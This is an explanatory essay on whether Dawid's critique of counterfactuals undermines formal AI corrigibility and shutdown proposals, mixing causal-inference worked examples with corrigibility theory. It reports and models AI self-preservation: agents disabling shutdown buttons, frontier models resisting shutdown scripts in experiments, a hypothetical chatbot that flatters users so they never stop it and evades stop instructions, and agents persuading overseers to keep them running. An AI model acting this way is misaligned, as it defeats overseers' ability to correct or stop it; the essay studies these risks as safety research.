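# Does Dawid's objection to counterfactuals apply to AI corrigibility and shutdown proposals?

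## The shutdown problem and three kinds of causal question

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept, and not to undermine, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Many proposals for defining corrigibility formally, or for designing agents that have it, use counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had gone differently. Examples include what the agent would have done had someone pressed the shutdown button, and what the overseer, the human who decides whether the agent may continue, would have said had the agent behaved otherwise. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), the statistician Philip Dawid argued that nobody can observe such outcomes or check the assumptions made about them, and that judging the likely effects of an action does not require counterfactuals. If he is right, some shutdown proposals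 may use quantities that no evidence could determine. Which ones do so depends on what their formulas refer to, and a proposal's wording is a poor guide to that.

### Why an agent might resist shutdown

The agents in this literature are mostly programs that pick whichever action has the highest expected score on a fixed measure of success, called their utility function. Suppose such an agent scores 100 units if it runs to the end and nothing if someone shuts it down. If the chance of shutdown is 30 percent, its expected score is 70. Disabling the shutdown button lowers its score by 10 units but removes the chance of shutdown, which raises its expected score to 90. The agent therefore disables the button, even if it has no fear of death or wish to survive.

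A reward for shutting down does not solve the problem. If the agent gets 200 units for stopping, its best course is to have itself stopped, if necessary by behaving so badly that someone presses the button. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved a general version of this result. Even if a manipulative action lowers the agent's utility, the agent does better by using it to prevent the press when the shutdown reward is low enough, and to cause the press when the reward is high enough. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the definition of "deception". They thought it unwise to build anything that runs that search.

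They asked instead for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

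None of their candidates met all five. The last two conflict, because keeping every subsystem stoppable takes time and effort that the agent could otherwise use to pursue its normal goal. A later result suggests that the problem is not just a poor choice of formula. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can satisfy all five across a class of decision problems in which, among other things, the agent can tamper with its own reward.

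Philosophers dispute how much of this carries over to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, some of which, such as respect for human preferences, could weigh against self-preservation. The argument therefore needs premises about all the agent's goals, which its proponents have not supplied. Thorstad is also cautious about the experiments. In the most comprehensive one, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent of runs. A team at Google DeepMind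 later eliminated the resistance in three models by spelling out how to comply. The task was harmless and the models date from 2025, so the results provide little evidence about a system whose continued operation would be dangerous. They do show that researchers can already test whether a working system would stop if told to.

### A model with five variables

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models the problem with five variables. Its example is a future chatbot rewarded in training for the time a person spends talking to it. The agent takes a first action, D1, such as steering the conversation. The user, acting as overseer, then gives an instruction, H, to continue (H=1) or shut down (H=0). The agent takes a second action, D2, such as complying or opening a new chat window and carrying on. S is whether the system has actually shut down (S=0) or is still running (S=1), and U is the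 value of the outcome to the user. Each variable influences the next in the chain D1 → H → D2 → S → U, and an earlier variable may also affect a later one directly.

Carey and Everitt separate D2 from S because the agent may have created other programs at D1 that keep running after it decides to stop. The user can also pull the plug, in which case D2 makes no difference. U is the user's utility, not the agent's. The chatbot is rewarded for conversation time, and a user may well be better off with less of it.

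Causal questions about these variables need a structural causal model. This is a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, together with a probability distribution over the noise terms. A noise term stands for everything the equation leaves out, and it is why two cases with the same listed causes can end differently. One draw of all the noise terms, followed through the equations in order, produces one case, which for the chatbot is one conversation. (In Carey and Everitt's version the two decisions have no equations until someone chooses a policy for the agent, and the policy then supplies them.)

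An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. To work out the effect of do(H=0), we replace the equation for H with H=0 and leave the other equations and the noise terms unchanged. The value S then takes in a given conversation is its potential response, S(0). Likewise, S(1) is its value under do(H=1).

In a version of the chatbot example with invented numbers, which shows what the model can do, half of all users are easily swayed. The chatbot flatters them at D1, and they always let it continue. If one of them did tell it to stop, it would open a new window. The chatbot does not flatter the other users, who tell it to stop half the time, and it obeys them.

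### Seeing, doing and looking back

We can tell from the logs how often the chatbot stops when a user tells it to. Every user who gave the instruction H=0 was of the second kind, and the chatbot stopped each time, so P(S=0 | H=0) = 1.

If every user told the chatbot to stop, it would stop only half the time, because the swayed users would now give the instruction too and the chatbot would ignore them. So P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1/2. An experimenter could discover this by sending the stop instruction in randomly chosen conversations. Carey and Everitt distinguish obedience, which requires P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, from obedience "on distribution", which requires only that the agent never ignore the instructions it actually receives. The chatbot is obedient only in the second sense, and only because it manipulates some users into not telling it to stop.

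The two questions can even lead to opposite verdicts. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which 74 percent of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32 percent of those who did not. Yet 25 percent would survive if everyone were given the drug, and 40 percent if no one were. Survival was higher among those who took the drug because doctors had been choosing the patients it suited.

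The third question is about a single past conversation. The user let the chatbot continue, and it did. Would it have stopped if the user had told it to? The probability that it would have is P(S(0)=0 | H=1, S=1). *Causality: A Brief Introduction* (Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate this by using the known facts to update the probabilities of the noise terms, replacing the equation for H, and then working out S again with the updated noise. In 75 of every 100 conversations, the user let the chatbot continue and it did. Of those 75, 50 were with swayed users and 25 with the others. The chatbot would have stopped only in the 25, so the probability is one third.

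Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, call the three levels seeing, doing and imagining. They remark that no conceivable experiment could sample what treatment would have done for patients who went untreated and died. The same holds for a finished conversation, since the user cannot go back and give the other instruction.

For this chatbot, though, data can settle the answer. Forcing the stop instruction on all 100 conversations would stop 50. The user would have given the instruction anyway in 25 of those. The other 25 must come from the 75 conversations in which the user let the chatbot continue, and it carried on in all 75, so the answer is again one third. This requires no assumption about any individual conversation except the modest one that the instruction works the same way whether the user or an experimenter sends it. The subtraction works because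 this chatbot always continues when permitted, so only its response to the stop instruction is uncertain.

### The coupling test

A less predictable chatbot makes both outcomes uncertain. Suppose its makers run a trial in which a coin toss sets H. The chatbot shuts down in 60 percent of conversations under H=0 and, because of faults and time limits, in 40 percent under H=1. Take again a conversation in which H was 1 and the chatbot carried on. Whether it would have stopped under H=0 depends on how the two outcomes go together in the same conversation. An assumption about that is a coupling. Three different couplings fit the trial perfectly:

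| Per 100 conversations | Outcomes aligned | Outcomes independent | Outcomes opposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stops under H=0 only | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Stops under either instruction | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Carries on under either instruction | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Stops under H=1 only | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Total stopping under H=0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Total stopping under H=1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Of those carrying on under H=1, share that would have stopped under H=0 | 1/3 | 3/5 | 1 |

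A bigger trial would measure the 60 and the 40 more precisely, but all three columns agree on both. The columns differ only in the first four rows and the last, and no trial can resolve those differences, because each conversation gets only one instruction. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, make the general point that researchers cannot recover the dependence between potential outcomes from observed data, even in randomised experiments. In a related theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, knowing the effects of every intervention still leaves some counterfactual questions open. The exceptions include models in which one variable copies another without noise.

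A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and partly identified if they only narrow it to a range. For the second chatbot, the trial narrows the share in the last row to between one third and one, and getting a single number requires a particular coupling. An interventional quantity depends only on the separate outcome distributions under each intervention. A cross-world quantity depends on how the same case would turn out under two incompatible settings.

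These definitions give a test for any formula in a shutdown proposal. A formula passes if its value stays the same when only the coupling changes and everything that observation and experiment could reveal is held fixed. Obedience passes, since P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is 0.6 in every column. The difference between the two shutdown rates also passes because it is 20 points in every column, even though it involves both instructions. The quantity in the last row fails because its value depends on the coupling. The first chatbot's value of one third passes, although the question behind it is counterfactual, because only one coupling is possible when an outcome never varies.

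A quantity that fails the test can still be meaningful, and some couplings are easy to accept. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which a player is offered $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, calls heads, and loses. Heads and tails gave the player the same chance of winning, so the interventional effect of calling heads is zero. The counterfactual effect is $10,000, since tails would have won. This assumes that the coin would have landed the same way whatever the player said, which few people would dispute. What to hold fixed is much less obvious when the coin is replaced by an agent that responds to the instruction, or by a human overseer whose instruction responds to the agent.

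Which proposals for AI systems that accept shutdown depend on cross-world quantities, and what happens to those proposals if Dawid is right? No published work appears to apply his objection to corrigibility. Soares and colleagues suggested that "counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might fix one fault in their leading candidate, but left the matter to future work. Carey and Everitt credit their modelling framework partly to a 2002 paper by Dawid, but they build it from structural equations, and Dawid (2014) presents an approach to causality without such deterministic functional relationships as more straightforward. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. It cites Dawid for the point that counterfactuals about an agent make no empirically verifiable claims when the analyst cannot simulate the agent again, but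 it does not discuss corrigibility. The argument therefore has to combine the literatures on causality and corrigibility, and the calculations for the two chatbots come from neither.

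## Dawid's case against counterfactuals

Dawid objects to a way of defining causal effects that the statistician Donald Rubin presented at University College London in the early 1970s and that many statisticians now treat as standard. Dawid, then a young lecturer there, heard the talk and thought it "absolutely the wrong way to go about things", as he later told Vovk and Shafer (2023) in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*. In Rubin's approach, every case has a potential response for each treatment before anyone chooses one. Someone with a headache has both a Y(1), the time the headache will last with aspirin, and a Y(0), the time it will last without. The effect of the aspirin on this headache is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody ever observes.

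Dawid has three objections, and a reader can accept one without the others. First, no data can show how the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are related in the same case. Second, treating both as facts that exist in advance assumes that the outcome is already determined. Third, a person deciding whether to take an aspirin needs only a forecast for each choice, not the pair.

### Two responses, one observation

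Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, expresses the first objection in a small model. The headache lasts Y(1) = μ₁ + E₁ with aspirin and Y(0) = μ₀ + E₀ without it. The averages are μ₁ and μ₀, and E₁ and E₀ are normally distributed noise terms with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ, which is the coupling. If ρ is 1, a headache that would last ten minutes longer than average with aspirin would also last ten minutes longer than average without it. If ρ is 0, knowing one duration doesn't help predict the other.

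By giving aspirin to some people and not to others, researchers can estimate μ₁, μ₀ and σ², and therefore the average of Y(1) − Y(0), which is μ₁ − μ₀. But the variance of Y(1) − Y(0), which measures how much the effect differs from person to person, is 2(1 − ρ)σ². This is zero if ρ is 1 and 2σ² if ρ is 0. To estimate ρ, researchers would have to observe the same headache both with and without aspirin, which is impossible.

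The same unknown affects what a doctor could tell a patient afterwards. Suppose headaches last 60 minutes on average with aspirin and 90 without, and one person took aspirin and had a headache for 90 minutes. In the model, the expected effect of the aspirin on that person is (1 − ρ)y + ρμ₁ − μ₀, where y is the observed duration. (The formula is Dawid's, but the minutes are invented, and he works with the logarithm of the time.) If ρ is 1, the expected effect is −30 minutes, meaning the aspirin shortened the headache. If ρ is 0, it is zero. If ρ is −1, it is +30 minutes, meaning the aspirin prolonged the headache. The same trial results are consistent with all three answers.

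Dawid calls causal conclusions "sheep" if they depend only on the two separate distributions and "goats" if they depend on anything more. Only sheep pass the coupling test. Goats are easy to miss because a fully specified model gives a number for them, just as it does for sheep. Someone using the model may not notice that another model gives a different number for a goat while fitting every possible observation equally well.

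A small change in a formula can turn a quantity that a trial can estimate into one that it can't. *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is* (Dawid, 2020) contrasts the average difference with the average ratio. The average of a difference always equals the difference of the averages, so E(Y(1) − Y(0)) = E(Y(1)) − E(Y(0)) whatever the coupling between Y(1) and Y(0). Each term on the right involves only one treatment, so a trial can estimate both. No such rule holds for the average ratio, E(Y(1)/Y(0)), which generally depends on the coupling.

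Averaging the ratios for individual headaches can make a pill with no average effect look harmful. Suppose half of all headaches last one hour and half last two, with or without the pill. The difference in averages is zero. If each headache would last equally long either way, the ratio of its length with the pill to its length without it is always 1, and so is the average ratio. But suppose the headaches that last one hour with the pill would have lasted two without it, and vice versa. The ratio is then 1/2 in half the cases and 2 in the other half, so its average is 1.25, and the pill seems to make headaches 25 percent longer. Inverting the ratio also gives an average of 1.25, so going without the pill seems to make them 25 percent longer too. An analyst could not tell these two situations apart from trial data, but can safely use the ratio E(Y(1))/E(Y(0)), which is 1 in both.

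Dawid sees the same problem in a 1935 dispute between Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, two founders of modern statistics. Neyman assumed that every plot in a field had a potential yield under each treatment. He took "no difference between the treatments" to mean that the average yield over all the plots would be the same under each treatment, though single plots might respond differently. On that reading, the standard test for a Latin square (a layout in which each treatment appears once in every row and column) is valid only if the treatments differ by the same amount on every plot, which corresponds to ρ = 1 in the headache model. The validity of a routine test would then depend on something that could not be determined from any harvest. Fisher thought Neyman had misstated the hypothesis, and Dawid agrees with Fisher.

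### Outcomes fixed in advance

The second objection concerns what potential responses represent. Structural models and potential responses both amount to an equation Y = f(X, U), in which the treatment X and a noise term U together fix the outcome Y exactly. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, point out that if U were a lasting trait of the person, aspirin would work exactly the same way every time they took it. Since that is rarely believable, U must also include whatever is peculiar to the occasion, perhaps even random error. Using the model then means assuming that the random error would have been the same if the person had chosen differently.

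Dawid sees no reason to believe this. He told Vovk and Shafer that he does not regard the future as determined, particularly when his own actions may affect it. An outcome may develop by chance after treatment, and then there may be no fact about how long a headache treated with aspirin would have lasted without it. This goes further than the first objection, which is only that nobody can find out. *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez*, a 2026 post on a statistics blog, reports that Spiegelman also criticizes the usual assumption that potential outcomes are deterministic, arguing that real outcomes are stochastic.

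This is the easiest of the three objections to resist. A deterministic equation with a suitable noise term can produce any pair of outcome distributions, and Dawid and Musio accept that a structural causal model can reproduce everything a chance-based model implies about interventions. An analyst can therefore calculate with potential responses without believing in them, and this is harmless as long as the answer depends only on the separate distributions. It becomes a problem when the answer depends on the noise being the same under both treatments. The first objection also remains even if we accept determinism, because nobody can observe both responses together, even if both are determined in advance.

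### What a decision needs

The third objection is that people can make decisions without the pair, so they don't have to put up with its defects. Someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache needs a probability distribution for the headache's duration Y under each action, P₁ with aspirin and P₀ without. If L(y) is the loss from a headache that lasts y minutes, aspirin is the right choice whenever the expected value of L(Y) is lower under P₁ than under P₀. The calculation never combines an outcome under P₁ with an outcome under P₀. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) extends this to any number of actions, and to losses that depend on the action as well as the outcome. For instance, carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, but it does affect whether the person gets wet.

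Trial data can help someone decide whether to take aspirin if the volunteers resemble that person. The person's headache is then comparable with those of the treated volunteers if they take the aspirin, and with those of the untreated volunteers if they don't. What would have happened to a treated volunteer without the tablet is irrelevant to the next person's headache. For this reason, Dawid suggests renaming most of causal inference "assisted decision making". Pearl complained that the approach was just statistical prediction, and Dawid agreed with that description.

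Dawid's approach still needs assumptions. In observational data, the people who took aspirin may have had worse headaches to begin with. Dawid acknowledges that such data alone cannot test the assumption that they didn't, but an experiment that assigns aspirin at random can. He objects to assumptions that no experiment can test, such as a coupling.

Dawid calls P₁ and P₀ hypothetical distributions. A hypothetical is about what would follow from a choice that is still open, while a counterfactual starts from a known outcome and supposes that something earlier had been different. "If I press the button tonight, will the agent stop?" is a hypothetical. "Would it have stopped if I had pressed the button last night?" is a counterfactual if nobody pressed it. Dawid complained to Vovk and Shafer that even philosophers rarely make the distinction. He had recently been to a conference called "Counterfactual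 prediction", which was about using data to predict what would happen if someone did something. A shutdown proposal may likewise be worded as a counterfactual when its formula contains only hypotheticals.

### Persuading an overseer

*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) uses a medical example in which 49 percent of patients do well with a treatment and 21 percent do well without it. The same figures can be applied to an agent that reports to its overseer before the overseer decides whether to let it run. Suppose a trial randomly assigns each overseer a persuasive or a neutral message, and 49 percent let the agent run after the persuasive message, compared with 21 percent after the neutral one. The net effect of persuasion is then 28 percentage points.

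It is tempting to conclude that the persuasive message changed the minds of 28 percent of overseers. That may be too low. Some overseers might let the agent run after a neutral message but stop it after a persuasive one, perhaps because the sales talk makes them suspicious. Let *a* be the percentage who would let it run after either message. Then:

- 49 − *a* percent would let it run only after the persuasive message.
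- 21 − *a* percent would let it run only after the neutral message.
- 30 + *a* percent would stop it after either.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 28 whatever *a* is, so the trial determines the net effect but not *a*. Since no percentage can be negative, *a* lies between 0 and 21. The message therefore turned between 28 and 49 percent of overseers from stopping to running, and between 0 and 21 percent from running to stopping. If *a* is 0, the message turned no one from running to stopping. If *a* is 21, no overseer would have let the agent run after both messages, and the persuasive one changed the decisions of 70 percent.

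Someone deciding whether to allow persuasive messages needs only the 49 and the 21 if they care only how often the agent keeps running. Dawid and Senn make the same argument about patients, in response to proposals by Pearl and others to choose treatments for individuals using estimates of how many patients a treatment would help and how many it would harm. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" and say that nobody should use it in practice.

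Their argument depends on what the decision-maker cares about. In the medical version, the treatment helps between 28 and 49 percent of patients and harms between 0 and 21 percent. A doctor might think that harming a patient who would otherwise have done well is three times as bad as helping one is good. If the treatment harms nobody, it scores 28 − 0 = 28 and the doctor should prescribe it. If it harms 21 percent, it scores 49 − (3 × 21) = −14 and the doctor should not. The trial data cannot establish which case is true. A doctor who weighted harm and help equally would get 28 in either case, because *a* would cancel.

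Dawid's claim that the two hypothetical distributions are enough "whatever loss function is used" applies only to losses that depend on what happens and what the decision-maker does, but this doctor's loss also depends on what would have happened otherwise. The preference is not absurd, since many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, although the doctor could not learn from any trial how well a treatment satisfied it. The third objection is conclusive only for people or agents who score actions by their outcomes.

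Medical statisticians study a group called compliers, the patients who would take a drug if assigned to it and would not take it otherwise. Dawid and Musio object that in general nobody can tell whether a patient is a complier from the treatment the patient was assigned and the treatment the patient took. If a patient's responses vary from one occasion to the next, so does membership of the group. Persuadable overseers, meaning those who would let the agent run only after the persuasive message, are a similar group. An overseer who is persuadable on Monday may not be on Friday, and a rule to protect persuadable overseers would then have no stable list of people to protect.

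### When the range shrinks to a point

Dawid and Senn note that such a range shrinks to a single value only if the outcome under one of the treatments is certain. The first chatbot met that condition because it always continued when permitted. If every overseer stopped the agent after a neutral message, *a* would have to be 0, and the persuasive message would have switched exactly 49 percent of overseers from stopping the agent to letting it run, and none the other way.

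The result extends to outcomes that are nearly certain. If a fraction p of overseers let the agent run after one message and a fraction q after the other, then *a*, as a fraction, cannot exceed p or q and cannot be less than p + q − 1. The width of the range is the smallest of p, 1 − p, q and 1 − q, which is the probability of the least likely outcome under either message. For 49 and 21 percent, this is 21 points. If 99 percent of overseers let the agent run after a persuasive message, the range would be at most one point wide, whatever they did after a neutral one. The coupling therefore matters less when the system is more predictable, and it may hardly matter for a system that is very reliable under one of the two settings.

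Better information can have the same effect. Suppose all junior staff let the agent run after a neutral message and no senior staff do, which accounts for the 21 percent. Researchers who know a person's seniority then know what that person would do after a neutral message. They can find *a* by counting how many junior staff let the agent run after a persuasive message, even though they have not observed anyone under both messages.

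Dawid and Senn make an exception for deterministic systems that people fully understand. Someone who knows exactly how such a system's inputs produce its outputs can work out what other inputs would have produced, without having to assume a coupling. Patients and overseers are not systems of this kind, but a program that engineers can rerun with a different input might be.

### Where counterfactuals are unavoidable

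Dawid's claim that counterfactuals are unnecessary is about the effects of causes, meaning what a possible action would bring about, though people sometimes take him to be against all counterfactuals. Dawid and Musio hold that counterfactuals are necessary for questions about the causes of effects, meaning whether something that has already happened was due to an earlier action.

Dawid and Musio's main example is a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs put forward two women's cases for closer attention, and Dawid and Musio use one of these women, whom they call Juanita, to separate the two kinds of question. If Juanita has yet to decide whether to take Lipitor, she can compare her risk of diabetes with and without it. If she has taken 80 mg a day for three years and has diabetes, she knows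 her dose and the outcome but not whether the drug caused the diabetes. The usual legal test is whether she would have developed diabetes but for the drug. The court found for Pfizer. It accepted only that the highest dose might cause diabetes, and held that neither woman had shown that the drug had caused hers.

The same kind of question arises about an overseer in the trial who received the persuasive message and let the agent run, with bad results. Would this overseer have stopped it after a neutral message? Of every 49 overseers who let it run after the persuasive message, between 28 and 49 would have stopped it after the neutral one, so the probability is between 57 and 100 percent. Dawid and Musio give a general formula for the lower limit, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the rate of letting the agent run after the persuasive message divided by the rate after the neutral one, here 49/21. If RR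 is greater than 2, the probability is over one half, which may be enough for a civil court that decides on the balance of probabilities, even though the range is wide.

This calculation assumes that we know which alternative to consider, but often we don't. Juanita's three years on 80 mg of Lipitor could be compared with no Lipitor, with 40 mg, or with two years on the same dose. Dawid and Musio also discuss the American states that sued tobacco companies for the extra healthcare costs caused by the companies' silence about the dangers of smoking. If the companies had spoken up, many people would have quit smoking and lived longer, and their extra years would have brought further medical costs. The states' claim seems to require a different comparison, with people who live as long as they actually did but in better health. Someone has to decide to hold lifespans fixed, even though the companies'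 silence affected them. Dawid and Musio call such choices "a matter of imagination rather than science".

So data narrow the answer to a range, and the question itself may have more than one reasonable reading. Dawid offers no solution, and told Vovk and Shafer, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

### The effect on those who were treated

Some questions that sound counterfactual need no coupling. One example is the effect of treatment on the treated, which is how much a treatment helped the people who received it. Dawid shows that researchers can estimate this effect without potential responses, even though it seems to require knowing how those same people would have fared without the treatment.

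Suppose that in normal operation the agent chooses which message to send, and sends the persuasive one to half of all overseers. Of the overseers who get the persuasive message, 52 percent let the agent run, compared with 30 percent of those who get the neutral one. These figures are invented but consistent with the 49 and 21 percent from the trial. We cannot simply subtract 30 from 52 to find the message's effect, because the agent may have picked overseers who already differed from the rest.

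The subtraction used for the first chatbot works here too. It needs the result of sending everyone the neutral message, which the trial puts at 21 percent. In normal operation, out of every 100 overseers, 26 let the agent run after a persuasive message and 15 after a neutral one, making 41. With neutral messages for all, only 21 do. The 50 overseers who would have received the neutral message anyway account for 15 of those, so the other 6 must come from the 50 who would have received the persuasive one. Persuasion raised the number in that group from 6 to 26, which is 40 percentage points. As a formula:

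effect on the treated = (E(Y) − E(Y | do(X=0))) / P(X=1) = (0.41 − 0.21) / 0.5 = 0.40

Here X=1 is the persuasive message, Y=1 means the overseer let the agent run, and E(Y) and P(X=1) describe normal operation. Comparing the two groups in the logs would have given 22 points, and the trial gives 28 for overseers in general. The agent's messages work best on the overseers it chooses to persuade, which is useful to know when the concern is manipulation.

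The formula assumes that some set of facts about the overseers, settled before the message is sent, links normal operation to the experiment. Among overseers who share those facts, the response must depend only on the message, not on whether the agent or an experimenter chose it. Dawid proves that every suitable set of facts gives the same answer, and nobody has to observe them.

In his 2020 lecture, Dawid renames this quantity the effect of treatment on the "treatable", which makes it a hypothetical. A patient whom doctors would judge suitable for a treatment can ask what to expect with and without it. Similarly, a company can ask what would happen if it sent the neutral message to the overseers its agent would try to persuade. The agent would select these overseers before anyone knows how they will respond.

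Adding the response to the description changes the result. Of the 26 overseers who received the persuasive message and let the agent run, somewhere between 20 and 26 would have stopped it after a neutral one, because at most 6 of the 50 would have let it run after both messages. The quantities that nobody can estimate, according to the same lecture, include the effect on treated people whose outcome is already known.

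## Replies to Dawid: structural models, bounds and chance-based counterfactuals

Dawid's 2000 paper appeared with comments from nine researchers, several of whom defended the quantities he wanted to abandon. Both sides now accept that experiments alone cannot determine most couplings. They disagree about what else could determine one, and about whether anyone should act on a quantity that depends on one.

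### Counterfactuals as consequences of laws

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, compares counterfactuals to physical laws. Under Ohm's law, the voltage across a resistor is proportional to the current. If the voltage is 10 volts at 2 amps, it would have been 15 volts at 3 amps, even though nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at once. Physicists do not find this mysterious, because they can test the law at other currents. In Pearl's view, every counterfactual is shorthand for a prediction of this kind.

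Pearl treats a structural equation y = f(x, u) as such a law. When treatment and outcome are both yes-or-no, the background factors u can have only four effects: they can bring about the outcome regardless of treatment, prevent it regardless of treatment, make it occur only with treatment, or make it occur only without treatment. The pair of potential responses Y(1) and Y(0) records which of the four applies. Pearl admits that this looks "horridly fatalistic" if u is a person's identity. But he takes u to cover everything that might affect the person's reaction, including events after the treatment, and on that reading he sees nothing odd in u determining the outcome.

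Pearl also calls Dawid's warning about untestable assumptions "either empty or self-contradictory". He argues that a wrong assumption does no harm if the conclusion drawn from it has no practical consequences, and that any consequences it does have provide a test. For example, someone whose headache has gone after an aspirin may wonder whether it would have gone anyway. Pearl reads this as a question about the next headache, namely whether aspirin tends to help people whom it seems to have helped before. Researchers could find out by following the same people through many headaches, provided the people do not change in the meantime.

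That proviso conflicts with his answer to the charge of fatalism. If u includes whatever was peculiar to Monday's headache, an untreated headache on Friday does not show how Monday's would have gone without the tablet. If u is a lasting trait, repeated trials can reveal both responses, but then aspirin must work the same way for that person every time. Researchers can at least investigate how much of a response is lasting. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn cite a study in which each volunteer took two formulations of a drug, twice each. It found no evidence that the difference between the formulations varied from person to person, and the average over all the volunteers was a better guide to any one of them than that volunteer's own results.

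Pearl's dilemma also leaves out conclusions that change what someone does without changing anything they will later observe. The doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as help will prescribe the treatment if it harms nobody and withhold it if it harms 21 percent of patients. In both cases, 49 percent of patients recover with the treatment and 21 percent without it, so the recovery figures never show whether the doctor was right about the harm.

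Pearl is more persuasive about method. He distinguishes a pragmatic empiricist, who insists on testable questions but will use any theory that helps to answer them, from a dogmatic one, who wants every step of the working to be testable too. He compares counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians use to prove facts about cosines that they could have proved without them. Statisticians could likewise have reached the main results of causal inference without counterfactuals, Pearl argues, but they did not. His argument is compatible with the coupling test, which applies only to the final quantity. Dawid's principle is that models which no observation can distinguish should lead to the same inference, and Pearl says that on a sensible reading this is just the requirement of identifiability.

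Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, accepted that Dawid's later framework can be used to answer questions about interventions, though not about the causes of effects. His main criticism was that the framework still needs the causal language it was designed to avoid, because an analyst must know which variables influence which before writing down its assumptions. He argued that people store causal knowledge as functions, as what "listens to" what, and that all counterfactuals can be derived once the functions are known. The functions are known for a resistor, but nobody has the function that turns a message and a state of mind into an overseer's decision, and a trial that measures 49 and 21 percent does not provide it.

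### Defenders who do without determinism

James Robins and Sander Greenland, who also commented on the 2000 paper, defended potential responses without tying them to determinism. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes their "all causes" approach. In a deterministic model, all the causes of an outcome other than the treatment together fix Y(1) and Y(0). In the chance-based version, they fix only the probability of the outcome under each treatment. Robins and Greenland then assumed that Y(1) and Y(0) are independent given those probabilities.

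This largely answers Dawid's second objection, since someone can now use potential responses and still believe that the future is open. It does not answer the first, because independence is itself a coupling, and they had to assume it.

Robins has since agreed with Dawid about which assumptions are acceptable. In *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, Richardson and Robins (2023) criticise the assumption that the noise terms of different equations are independent, which is standard in structural causal models and also found in some shutdown models. They object that it is untestable and yields answers that no randomised experiment on the same variables could provide. In their approach, each assumption concerns the outcomes under a single intervention. For example, an analyst may assume that people's choice of treatment is unrelated to Y(1) and to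 Y(0) separately, without assuming that it is unrelated to the pair. An analyst can therefore keep Rubin's notation while observing most of Dawid's restrictions.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl's own school has proved a general version of Dawid's first objection, the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and his co-authors. It concerns the three levels of seeing, doing and imagining, and shows that the answers at one level generally don't determine the answers at the next level up. As *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) puts it, we can usually find a second model that gives the same answers at the lower level and different answers at the higher one. The higher levels do determine the lower ones. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that the counterfactuals in a model determine the effects of all interventions, and these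 determine what a passive observer would see, because observing amounts to an intervention that sets nothing.

The trial of persuasive messages illustrates the step from doing to imagining. Overseers fall into four groups according to how they would respond to the two messages. The trial fixes the sizes of these groups only when every overseer responds the same way to one of the messages, which leaves two groups empty. Otherwise, models with different group sizes fit the trial's results equally well. If the four sizes were picked at random, there would be no chance that two of them were exactly zero. In this sense, the theorem holds for "almost every" model.

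The theorem allows that the range of possible answers can be narrow, and that data can settle some questions that sound counterfactual, such as the effect of treatment on the treated. But Pearl accepts the general point, writing in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that purely interventional information cannot answer any counterfactual question involving retrospection. His remaining hope is that researchers often have more than interventional information.

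### Adding what people choose for themselves

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, show that records of people's own choices can reveal effects that trial results alone do not. Suppose 10 percent of patients die in a trial, with or without the drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. Now suppose that, outside the trial, everyone survives, whether or not they choose the drug. The drug must then affect some patients. Deaths occur only when an experimenter assigns patients a treatment they would not have chosen, so their own choices must have been protecting them.

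Their main example, with invented figures, is the source of the 49 and 21 percent that Dawid and Senn discuss. Men and women respond identically in the trial, and 70 percent of each choose the drug when free to do so. Only the recovery rates outside the trial differ:

| Per 100 patients | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recover in the trial with the drug | 49 | 49 |
| Recover in the trial without it | 21 | 21 |
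| Recover among the 70 who choose the drug | 19 | 49 |
| Recover among the 30 who avoid it | 21 | 21 |
| Helped by the drug | 28 | 49 |
| Harmed by the drug | 0 | 21 |

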